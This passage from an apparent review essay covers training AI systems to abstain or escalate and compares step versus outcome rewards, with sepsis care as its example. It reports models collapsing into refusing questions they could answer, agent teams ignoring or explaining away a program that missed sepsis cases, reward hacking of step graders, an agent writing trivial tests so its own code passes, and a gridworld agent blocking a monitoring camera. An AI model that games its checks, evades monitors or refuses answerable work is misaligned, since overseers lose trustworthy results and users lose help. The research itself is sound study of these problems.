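Once the model has almost stopped answering, it gets very little feedback that could make it start again. If it answers with probability $P$, the strength of the training signal is proportional to $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 when $P$ is 50% but only about 0.001 when $P$ is 0.1%. The penalty that developers usually add for drifting too far from the original model also pulls it back towards answering, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so a developer who watches only that number will think training is going well.

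They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with short factual questions. They mixed easy and hard questions so that answering everything would lose points, and made the model begin each response by choosing whether to answer or refuse. They then tracked 500 other questions that the model could usually answer. Within ten training updates, the median probability of answering one of these fell from about 100% to less than 1% in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so training had made it refuse without erasing its knowledge. In a control experiment, they changed only one thing, removing the reward signal from the hard questions. The median stayed at 100%, which is strong evidence that the penalties on hard questions caused the collapse.

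A larger model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten updates, although before training it already declined about half of the questions it could answer. It stayed collapsed for roughly 6,000 updates, then partly recovered. By the end, it answered at least half of the tracked questions almost every time, but its average probability of answering was 65%. The researchers ran this experiment only once.

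Che and colleagues address this by not letting the model abstain during training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, so it keeps getting feedback. Developers reward it much as in RLCR, but with more weight on correctness than on the Brier score. A separate rule compares the reported confidence with the threshold only when the system is in use.

With this method, the small model's confidence cleared the threshold on about 80% of the easier questions, up from 47%. In the single run with the larger model, the share reached 98%. However, the researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state with a simple added component, so the experiments don't show that confidence stated in words would work as well. The experiments also covered only one family of models. The collapse depends on the training questions, and a developer whose model can already answer most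 of them well enough should not encounter it.

### When training cancels the penalty

Some common training methods also change the threshold without the developer noticing. They sample several responses to the same question, subtract the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divide by the standard deviation. If a model refuses seven times out of eight and gives one wrong answer, which loses 4 points, the wrong answer scores −2.65 after these two steps. It would score the same if a mistake lost 1 point or 99, because the division cancels the size of the penalty. A single correct answer among seven refusals scores +2.65. The model therefore learns to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, and the intended threshold of 80% becomes 50%.

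In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), He, He and colleagues found the same cancellation while trying to explain why earlier researchers could not train one model to follow different thresholds. In their method, the user states a target in the prompt, such as 90%, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right is higher. They dropped the division by the standard deviation and, as training went on, scaled down the rewards for high targets so that a few very large penalties would not dominate.

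The model learned to respond to the target without collapsing. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which a model with 4 billion parameters abstained rose from about 19% to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% target.

This result is consistent with the prediction by Che and colleagues that a collapse occurs only if answering everything loses points on average. He and colleagues trained with targets spread between 0% and 90%, and answering usually gains points at the low targets, which may have prevented a collapse. With either method, a hospital could lower the threshold during a busy night shift and raise it in the morning.

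### Rewarding the model for naming what is missing

A bare refusal tells the doctor who takes over very little about the case. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model to explain why it could not answer. They used questions with missing information, such as a mathematics problem that asks for $x^2+y$ but never defines $y$. The model earned 0.3 points for answering "I don't know" to such a question and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what was missing. A second model checked the explanation against a reference. On questions that had an answer, the model earned 1 point for a correct answer, earned nothing for a wrong one and lost 1 point for refusing.

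Rewarding the explanation also lowers the confidence needed to justify refusing when the model can identify what is missing. Suppose the model would have a 50% chance of answering correctly if the question were answerable. If it cannot identify what might be missing, refusing has the higher expected reward only when the model puts the probability that the question is unanswerable above 83%. If it can identify exactly what would be missing, that threshold falls to 60%.

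| Version of the 3-billion-parameter model | Refused unanswerable questions | Also named what was missing | Correct on answerable questions | Refused answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 0.6% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| Full method | 68.1% | 55.1% | 57.2% | 20.4% |
| No reward for the explanation | 64.5% | 50.2% | 55.9% | 17.2% |
| No penalty for refusing answerable questions | 82.4% | 63.8% | 46.1% | 36.2% |
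| No unanswerable questions in training | 4.4% | 3.1% | 67.5% | 0.5% |

The trained model named the missing piece more often than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, which did so on 46.5% of the unanswerable questions. But the reward for the explanation accounts for only about five percentage points of the improvement. Before the reinforcement learning, Liang and colleagues had trained the model on worked examples of good refusals, and this alone raised its rate from 0.6% to 37.0%.

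Liang and colleagues conclude that their method preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the untrained model. But the last row suggests that including unanswerable questions in training lowered performance, because the same training without them produced a model that was right about ten percentage points more often and almost never refused a question it should have answered.

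The reward also doesn't discourage bad guesses. If the model can tell that a question has an answer, a wrong answer loses no points and refusing loses one, so it should guess however unsure it is. The reward would suit a system that needs to notice a missing lactate result, but not one that has every result and still cannot tell whether the patient has sepsis.

### COMPOSER in the emergency department

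*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis risk. COMPOSER condenses a patient's vital signs, test results and other data into a shorter list of numbers, then compares this list with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the patient does not resemble either group closely enough, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no risk score. This can happen because of a data entry error, too many missing tests or an unusual patient.

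In more than six million assessments from two health systems, COMPOSER gave this label to roughly 20% of assessments of patients without sepsis and 8% of assessments of patients with it. At a hospital that had not supplied training data, it produced 78% fewer false alarms in the emergency department than an ordinary neural network with the same inputs. The two models differed in other ways, so the label may not account for the whole reduction.

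By the definitions used so far, COMPOSER abstains but does not escalate, since nobody has to act on an indeterminate case. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat such a patient differently from one with a low score. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by cause, so that one with many missing values could prompt a recommendation to order more tests.

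The evidence that COMPOSER helps patients comes from two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the two years before COMPOSER's alerts began with 1,152 from the five months after. The alerts went to nurses, who decided whether to involve a doctor. In more than half of cases, the nurse chose the option to notify a doctor immediately.

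In-hospital mortality among patients with sepsis was 10.3% before the alerts and 9.5% after. Using a statistical model that adjusted for the season, the patients' health and other factors, Boussina and colleagues estimated that it would have been 11.4% without the alerts. They therefore credit COMPOSER with lowering mortality by 1.9 percentage points, which means about 22 lives saved. The share of patients who received the full recommended package of sepsis care was 53.4%, compared with an expected 48.4%.

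These results are encouraging, but the study design is weak. Observed mortality fell by 0.8 points, and the rest of the estimated benefit comes from a rise that the statistical model predicted but that did not happen. The study had no random assignment and no comparison group from the same months. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two sites. The researchers did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. Several of them co-founded a company that sells decision support tools, according to HealthDay's *AI Model for Early Prediction of Sepsis Improves Outcomes* (2024).

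As with Epic's revised model, the alerts may also have changed who counted as having sepsis, because antibiotics were part of the definition. The departments recorded about 7.2 sepsis patients a day before the alerts and 7.9 after. If the alerts led doctors to treat some milder cases that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, the death rate among recorded patients would fall even if the alerts saved no one. This explanation is possible but not likely, because the season could also account for the increase, and patients in the two periods were about equally ill when they met the definition.

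The study tested the whole alert system, so it provides no evidence about whether the "indeterminate" label helped or harmed the patients who received it.

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version, COMPOSER-LLM, which uses a language model to gather more evidence when the risk score is uncertain, between 0.5 and 0.75. The language model extracts signs and symptoms from the clinical notes, explains each one, and helps assess which other diagnoses might fit. This happened about ten times a day on average, and limiting it to uncertain scores kept computing costs down. Having the model read the notes takes no staff time, so it is a sensible step to try before interrupting a doctor.

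### What clinicians do when the AI defers

Researchers who simulate escalation usually assume that a human who receives a case will decide as they would without an AI system. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. They chose which of three treatments to give.

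Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with an AI model that estimated the likelihood of each disease. One randomly chosen group saw every estimate. For the other group, the researchers used the known diagnoses to identify the wrong estimates, and replaced all of these and a few correct ones with the message "the model defers to you". Clinicians in this group first had to confirm they understood that the message did not mean the patient was free of the disease.

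The table compares decisions about the diseases for which the researchers would hide the estimate.

| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's estimate, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the bad estimates removed the excess of unneeded treatments but not the excess of missed treatments. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the overall drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the disease was absent, despite the confirmation. Alternatively, the estimates still on the screen may have drawn attention to the other diseases.

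These errors matter a great deal if a missed treatment does more harm than an unneeded one. The earlier sepsis example assigned 100 units of harm to a missed case and 20 to a needless treatment. With those values, and if half of the decisions concern patients who need the treatment, the average harm would be 19.5 units without AI, 26.0 with the bad estimates and 25.1 with the message. On these assumptions, deferring does only slightly less harm than showing the clinician a wrong answer, even though the researchers knew almost perfectly which estimates to hide.

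The experiment was an online survey in which the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison. The problem may also fade with experience with such tools. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used them in practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to test that difference properly, and the experienced group also included more physicians.

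Designers therefore have to estimate $h$ in the escalation formula from cases that the system actually handed over, because a doctor's accuracy when working alone may overstate it. The wording of the handover probably matters too. The careful system in the first example gave the doctor a probability, the test results behind it and a time limit for the examination, which makes it harder to mistake silence for reassurance. Jabbour and colleagues did not test such a message.

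### Escalation within teams of AI agents

When several AI agents share the work, problems can also get lost before they reach a human. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reported that teams of models behaved less ethically than single models across 12 tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why. One of its tasks was to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis.

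The job went either to one agent or to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, because catching that many cases in the test data would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide which goal mattered more.

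Programs built by teams caught far fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's when the agents ran on the more capable models. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7, and about 1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models did not have larger gaps on every task. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap when the job was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation.

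The agents' transcripts suggest that responsibility was diffused across the team. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover this, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. Across the five models, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The model that labelled these behaviours had access to the outcome of each run, which may have biased its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

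Srinivasan and colleagues made escalation compulsory by telling the programmers to report any safety concern to the manager, who would decide what to do. This did not close the gap, and neither did having the agents review each other's work. A likely reason is that agents who check only their own part of the program seldom find a concern to report.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it. Teams organised this way caught about as many sepsis cases as a single agent did. The researchers changed the agents' instructions, not a training reward, and tested only Claude models. But the results suggest that a team's objective should reward checking the finished system as well as passing on problems that come up.

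## Do systems learn better from graded steps or from graded results?

Developers could grade each step a system takes, such as gathering evidence, stating a probability or escalating, or they could grade only the final result and let the training algorithm determine which steps helped. Researchers have compared these approaches mostly on mathematics problems. Training on final answers needs far less labelling and can produce about as many correct answers, although the reasoning behind them is more often wrong. Grading steps helps when correct answers are too rare to learn from, but it does harm if a system can earn good grades without making progress.

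### How developers train a grader

A process reward model learns from labels on individual steps, while an outcome reward model learns from solutions labelled right or wrong as a whole. Both can produce a score after every step. Developers use the scores to pick the best of many sampled solutions, or as rewards during training.

Labels for final answers are easy to produce in mathematics because a computer can compare two numbers. Step labels are harder to get. Uesato and colleagues asked people to mark the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that was wrong or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct answer. Every step before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. The researchers discarded about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels. OpenAI's 2023 project on process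 supervision collected 800,000 step labels.

A cheaper method replaces the annotators with repeated attempts. Developers take a partial solution, let a model finish it $N$ times, and score the latest step by the share of attempts that end in the right answer:

$$\hat v(h_t,a_t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ is correct and 0 if not. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) used a search built on this idea to produce more than 1.5 million step labels without human annotators. However, as *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out, such a label estimates the chance of later success, which is different from whether the step is correct. If a model adds two numbers wrongly but catches the error in six of eight attempts, the wrong step scores 75%. A correct step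 scores zero if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model.

This weakness shows up when graders have to find the first wrong step in a solution. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) compared many graders on ProcessBench, a benchmark for that task. A grader trained on OpenAI's human labels scored 56.5 out of 100. One built on the same base model but trained on sampled continuations scored 28.9. A more recent sampling method reached 61.7 with a newer model, so better methods can narrow the gap.

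Developers can also ask a language model to judge each step. In the same comparison, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored about 79 without special training. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes two flaws in graders that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The graders' scores cluster near 0 or 1, so they express little uncertainty, and a grader that has marked one step wrong becomes more likely to mark later steps wrong.

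A computer can check whether some mathematics is correct, but nobody has an equivalent checker for the decision to order a lactate test. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, and uses them to train a grader that reads proofs in ordinary prose.

### The first comparisons

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model either with final answers alone or with complete human solutions to imitate, which is a process-based method. For each problem, they sampled 96 solutions and chose an answer by majority vote or using a reward model.

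| Training | How they chose the answer | Wrong answers | Correct answers with faulty working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced similar numbers of wrong answers, even though a final answer takes at most a few tokens of labelling and a full solution takes hundreds. The models differed more in their working. One model trained on final answers correctly calculated that a man uses 12 face masks, but its working included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for faulty working are rough, because annotators checked only 200 problems per model and often disagreed. The 12.4% in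 the table falls to 2.1% if both annotators had to find a mistake and rises to 22.8% if only one did.

The outcome reward model judged steps fairly well. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. When they used the reward model's scores to train the model that had learned from final answers, the rate of faulty working fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. An outcome-based signal can therefore improve the process, at least for arithmetic.

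OpenAI's project used MATH, a harder set of problems, and found a clearer advantage for step labels, including in the correctness of final answers. When its process reward model chose from many sampled solutions, the chosen solutions were correct on 78% of a representative set of test problems, significantly more than with outcome supervision. Carefully selecting which solutions to send to annotators also made the labels more useful. The project tested how well the models chose among solutions, so it left open whether step grades would work as well when used as rewards during training.

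### Why reasoning models came to learn from results

The best-known answer comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding it for solving mathematics, coding and logic problems correctly and for keeping its reasoning and answer in separate marked sections. During training, its accuracy on the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write longer solutions, recheck its work and try alternatives, although DeepSeek didn't directly reward these habits.

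DeepSeek had tried process reward models and gave three reasons for dropping them. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. And when a model grades the steps, the system being trained learns to exploit the grader's mistakes, and retraining the grader takes more computing power. DeepSeek's researchers added that their failure did not show that the approach could never work.

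Rewarding only results also left problems that DeepSeek had to fix. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, the company added a simple process-based reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. For open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer, DeepSeek still used learned reward models. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps because longer use led to reward hacking.

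*Stop Summation* (2025) shows how a model can exploit step grades. When researchers rewarded the sum of the step scores, the model wrote more steps of general thinking, which the grader scored highly, and fewer that attempted to solve the problem. In one run, training collapsed after 365 updates. With a different reward calculation, the model put everything into one enormous step, and in other cases it gave replies such as "Thank you." *Stop Summation* proposes scoring a solution by its worst step, so that adding easy steps cannot raise the score.

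### Combining the two signals

A reward for correct answers gives no guidance when every attempt fails. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem and tries eight times, all eight attempts will fail about 66% of the time. When that happens, a model trained by comparing each attempt with the group's average learns nothing from the rewards. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH problems, and still did so on 39.9% after a full pass through the training data.

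Their method trains on correctness when some attempts succeed and others fail, and uses step scores only when all of them fail. This improved average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 20% for the small model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters. When they combined the step scores into a single reward and trained on that alone, the step scores rose but the number of correct answers stayed flat.

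Others combine the signals when they train the grader. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a small number of step labels together with many outcome labels. Its grader tracks whether each step breaks the reasoning or repairs an earlier break, so that the final state should match the outcome. Fan and colleagues use only outcome labels. Their grader marks each step of a solution and predicts whether the final answer is correct, but they reward it only for the prediction. With 3,200 labelled solutions, its score on ProcessBench rose from 60.3 to 85.2, well above the scores of the graders trained on human step labels.

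In a comparison on a very small model, step rewards did better on accuracy but not on the quality of the working. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on grade-school problems. The step reward was the share of the model's calculations that matched a reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many calculations.

| Reward | Correct answers | Solutions with valid working | Average difference from reference length |
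|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 steps |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 steps |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 steps |

Palandye and colleagues report that step rewards improved accuracy and made reasoning more valid, but their table shows that reasoning was not more valid in the model trained on steps alone. That model often repeated itself or drifted off course before reaching the right calculation. Giving the final answer a little weight seems to have prevented this, with a small loss of accuracy. The working was checked on only 45 questions, so 22% and 40% represent 10 and 18 solutions. A mixture with 10% of the weight on steps scored 49.3%, worse than final answers alone, which suggests that the two signals can also interfere with each other.

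### How much a final result can reveal about the steps

Mathematicians have asked whether these differences arise from the training methods or because the results contain too little information. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, results carry almost as much information as step grades. They assume that the final score is the sum of hidden scores for the steps. An algorithm can then estimate the hidden scores from many totals, much as a shopper could work out the price of each item from enough receipts that list the items and only the total price.

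Apart from a constant factor, the error in estimating how well a policy will perform is at most

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of scored attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate scoring rules, one of which must be the true rule, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The coverage measure $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some situation and how often the data contain it. With $C$ fixed, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many attempts for the same bound. That is much more data but still feasible, so Jia and colleagues conclude that any large advantage of step grades in practice probably comes from imperfect algorithms.

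The coverage condition is hard to meet in a hospital. If doctors ordered a lactate test for 1% of a group of patients and a new policy orders it for all of them, $C$ is at least 100, and the bound requires a hundred times as many cases as it would for a policy that copies the doctors. If the doctors never ordered the test for that group, a system can't learn anything about it from the results.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a gloomier conclusion for long chains in which each step blurs the effects of earlier ones. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the signal about a step survives each later step. After $k$ more steps, only $\eta^k$ of it is left. With $n$ observed results and an initial signal of strength $\Delta^2$, the results can be used to judge steps up to about

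$$k=\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

steps before the end. Emadi's example is a semiconductor process with 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers and a signal strength of 0.2. If 85% of the signal survives each stage, the limit is about 47 stages, so the factory needs at least one inspection along the way. If 90% survives, the limit is 72 and a final test is enough. More data help only slowly. At 85%, four times as many wafers would extend the limit by fewer than nine stages.

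The two results are compatible because in Emadi's setting the coverage number $C$ grows exponentially with the length of the chain. A sepsis case has far fewer than 50 decisions, but each may affect the outcome only slightly, and a hospital sees fewer patients than a factory makes wafers. If each step halved the signal and the hospital had 200 outcomes, the limit would be about five steps.

Emadi also warns against adding up step scores when a single error ruins the result. A chain of 100 steps with 99% accuracy per step has an expected score of 99 out of 100, but only a 37% chance of containing no errors. Scoring a chain by its worst step makes sense for a proof but less sense for a diagnosis, where a redundant blood test wastes money without making the conclusion wrong.

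### When step rewards change the goal

Even accurate step scores can teach the wrong behaviour if the reward for taking steps outweighs the reward for finishing. Suppose a correct diagnosis earns 10 points, each test loses 1, and developers add a bonus of 2 for each test to encourage the system to gather evidence. A system that orders the one useful test and then diagnoses correctly earns $10-1+2=11$. If it first orders four useless tests as well, it earns $10-5+10=15$. Each useless test adds 1 point, so the system scores highest by ordering as many as it can.

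In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) state exactly when this problem is absent. For a history $h$, let $\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{process}}(h)$ be the actions that lead to the highest total of step rewards, and $\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{outcome}}(h)$ the actions that lead to the best expected outcome. Maximising the step rewards always produces outcome-optimal behaviour if and only if

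$$\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{process}}(h)\subseteq\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{outcome}}(h)\quad\text{for every } h.$$

The bonus of 2 violates this condition. Once the useful result is in, giving the diagnosis is best for the outcome, but ordering another test is best for the total reward. A bonus of 0.5 would remove the incentive for useless tests, since each would lose half a point. It could still encourage a test whose benefit is slightly smaller than its penalty.

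Potential-based shaping, a method from 1999, satisfies the condition without any such tuning. Developers choose a function $\Phi(h)$, called the potential, that measures how far the system has progressed. The extra reward for a step is the change it produces,

$$F_t=\gamma\,\Phi(h_{t+1})-\Phi(h_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the same discount factor that training applies to later rewards. In the example, let $\gamma$ be 1 and let $\Phi$ be 0 at the start, 2 once the system has the useful result, and 0 again when the case is closed. The useful test then earns 2 extra points, a useless test earns none, and the final diagnosis gives the 2 points back.

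| Tests ordered | No bonus | Bonus of 2 per test | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| One useful test | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| One useful and four useless tests | 5 | 15 | 5 |

Shaping doesn't change the total reward for a case, because the extra rewards cancel out by the end. It helps because the system receives part of its reward straight after the useful test, which makes it easier for the training algorithm to identify what helped. The 2 points have to be taken back by the end of the case. Otherwise, training would reward the system for ordering the test even when it was unlikely to change the patient's treatment.

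A natural potential for diagnosis is the expected score of the best decision given the results so far. The average extra reward for ordering a test then equals the test's value of information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests using the share of reasoning steps that a verifier finds valid as the potential, and presents the guarantee as a reason to use process reward models. But the guarantee applies only when the extra reward is the change in a potential, not when a developer adds up raw step scores. The guarantee also assumes that the system maximises the whole sum of rewards, so it does not cover Farquhar and colleagues' proposal to score each action on its own.

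Jia and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about labels from sampled continuations. They prove that it is safe to reward a step for how much better it is than the policy's usual choice at that point, whereas rewarding the chance of eventual success can produce a worse policy. For example, a step should get no reward if the chance of success was 90% before it and is still 90% after it.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of misaligned step rewards on a task much like requesting medical tests. A model had to identify a hidden target and could buy noisy evidence from several tools, but the more it spent, the less it earned for a correct answer. Models trained on different rewards learned different rules for when to buy evidence and when to answer. When the researchers brought the step rewards closer to the ordering that the outcome implied, the models' choices shifted with them.

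Shaping preserves the outcome-based objective, including its faults. If developers score only whether the diagnosis is correct and ignore the greater harm of a missed case, shaping will help the system learn that mistaken priority faster.

### From mathematics to diagnosis

Uesato and colleagues expected the two signals to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong step in arithmetic rarely leads to the right number. A wrong step in a yes-or-no diagnosis often still leads to the right answer. The earlier system always answers "no sepsis" and is right 90% of the time, so scoring steps by sampling its continuations would give almost any step about 90%, whether it was a well-chosen test or a pointless one. Developers would also need to restart the same case many times, which they can do with an algebra problem, but for a patient they would need a simulation.

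Fan and colleagues predict from their theory that outcome labels will teach a grader about steps only if the correctness of the steps largely determines the result. In their experiments, the method raised one model's score for finding errors in mathematics by about 25 points. For agents that search for information and use tools, it raised the same model's accuracy at finding the first error only from 43.7% to 49.1%, and another model became worse at judging multi-step questions. The gains are not directly comparable because the measures differ, but the pattern fits the prediction.

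Labeling steps directly doesn't avoid the difficulty, because people need a standard for applying the labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether an agent's individual action is correct, so its correctness has to be estimated from what eventually happens. Step labels estimated this way still depend on outcomes, which they were supposed to avoid.

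*VersaPRM* (2025), which extends process reward models to subjects beyond mathematics, offers a workable alternative for some cases. Under its labelling rules, a step is good if it is correct, easy to verify and a reasonable direction to try, even if it leads nowhere. A sensible lactate test that came back normal would therefore be labelled good, and repeating it for no reason would rank lower. But the rules also label a step bad if checking it takes extensive effort, so many sound clinical judgements would be labelled bad.

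Some parts of a clinical decision have checkable answers. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a grader for systems that look up information to assess whether each step follows logically and whether the retrieved passages support it. *BioPRM* (2026) similarly checks each step of a laboratory protocol for consistency. A grader for sepsis advice could likewise confirm that a quoted lactate value matches the record and that the system used the right patient's blood count. But experienced doctors may disagree about whether those results justify waiting two hours before giving antibiotics, and training a grader on their labels would teach it the average of their opinions.

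## Can approving steps in advance prevent the gaming of results?

A system gains nothing from corrupting the measurement of results if its training never uses those results. Developers can arrange this by having an overseer judge each step before seeing its consequences, and rewarding the system only for that approval. For example, doctors' approval is imperfect because they disagree about how long to wait before giving antibiotics, but it can still keep a system from learning plans that no doctor would have endorsed. The method has worked in a few small experiments. However, the system can still mislead its overseer, and it will not learn good plans that the overseer fails to recognise.

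### The case for ignoring consequences

Suppose a hospital rewards an AI system for lowering the death rate among patients recorded as having sepsis. The system could lower the rate by recommending cultures and antibiotics for mildly ill patients, who would then meet the definition of sepsis and count as survivors. If the reward instead depends on how doctors rate each recommendation before anyone acts on it, and not on the death rate, the system gets no reward for changing who is counted.

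Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) makes this argument. Designers cannot specify an objective such as "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so they reward proxies, and Ought expects more capable systems to work ever harder to score well on them. If the easiest way to do so is to compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution, some system will eventually do it. Ought proposes judging each part of a system by how well it fills a role that people understand.

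Holden Karnofsky made a simpler version of the argument in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), an essay about an imaginary company that is close to building very powerful AI. The company could ask a system to write a plan that looks good to humans, rather than to achieve the goal itself. It would then reward the system for how sensible the plan looks, regardless of how well the plan later works. To cheat, the system would have to fool the person who reads the plan. That gives it far fewer things to tamper with than a measurement of results, which could depend on many sensors, accounts and records. Karnofsky presents this as one of several ways to build limited systems that are unlikely to be dangerous, not as a complete solution.

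### How MONA changes the objective

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning counts expected later rewards as well as the reward for the current step, so even when every step is graded, a system can profit from a poor step that makes later grades easier to earn. MONA replaces those later rewards with the overseer's approval. It favours the action that maximises

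$$r(h_t,a_t)+A(h_t,a_t),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the step and $A$ is the approval.

The training is "myopic" because it gives an action no credit for any reward that arrives after that step, but the approval is "non-myopic" because the overseer looks ahead. A system trained this way can still carry out long plans. For example, it might order a lactate test because doctors approve of ordering it, even though the result will help only later. Developers can implement this by splitting each recorded attempt into single steps, adding the approval to each step's reward, and then using an ordinary training algorithm.

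Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get the high score. They say an agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing in a way that can raise the score that training maximises. They prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while MONA limits this incentive to the immediate situation, its reward and the approval. An agent trained with MONA therefore has no incentive to tamper now with a measurement that will matter later.

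The theorem also shows that the agent still has an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval, which is a weakness. Even without an incentive to carry out a harmful plan, an agent might take the first step because it looked good for another reason, and then find the second step rewarding on its own. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such plans, which seems reasonable, but they could not prove that it won't happen.

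### Easy tests and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in all three of their main experiments. Both methods used the same rewards for the same steps, so any difference in results came from how many earlier steps each method credited for a later reward.

In one experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model graded the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The program then earned points for the share of the first model's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length.

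After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The ordinary agent earned more reward in training, but the MONA agent did better on thorough tests that the researchers had kept back.

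The set-up was somewhat artificial. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Without that instruction, the ordinary agent still learned to cheat, while the MONA agent learned nothing new.

In another experiment, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. The designers wanted only one box in the hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push in both. Each box earns 1 point and each move loses 0.01. If the intended solution takes 6 moves, it earns 0.94 points. If the cheat takes 15, it earns 1.85, so ordinary training favours the cheat.

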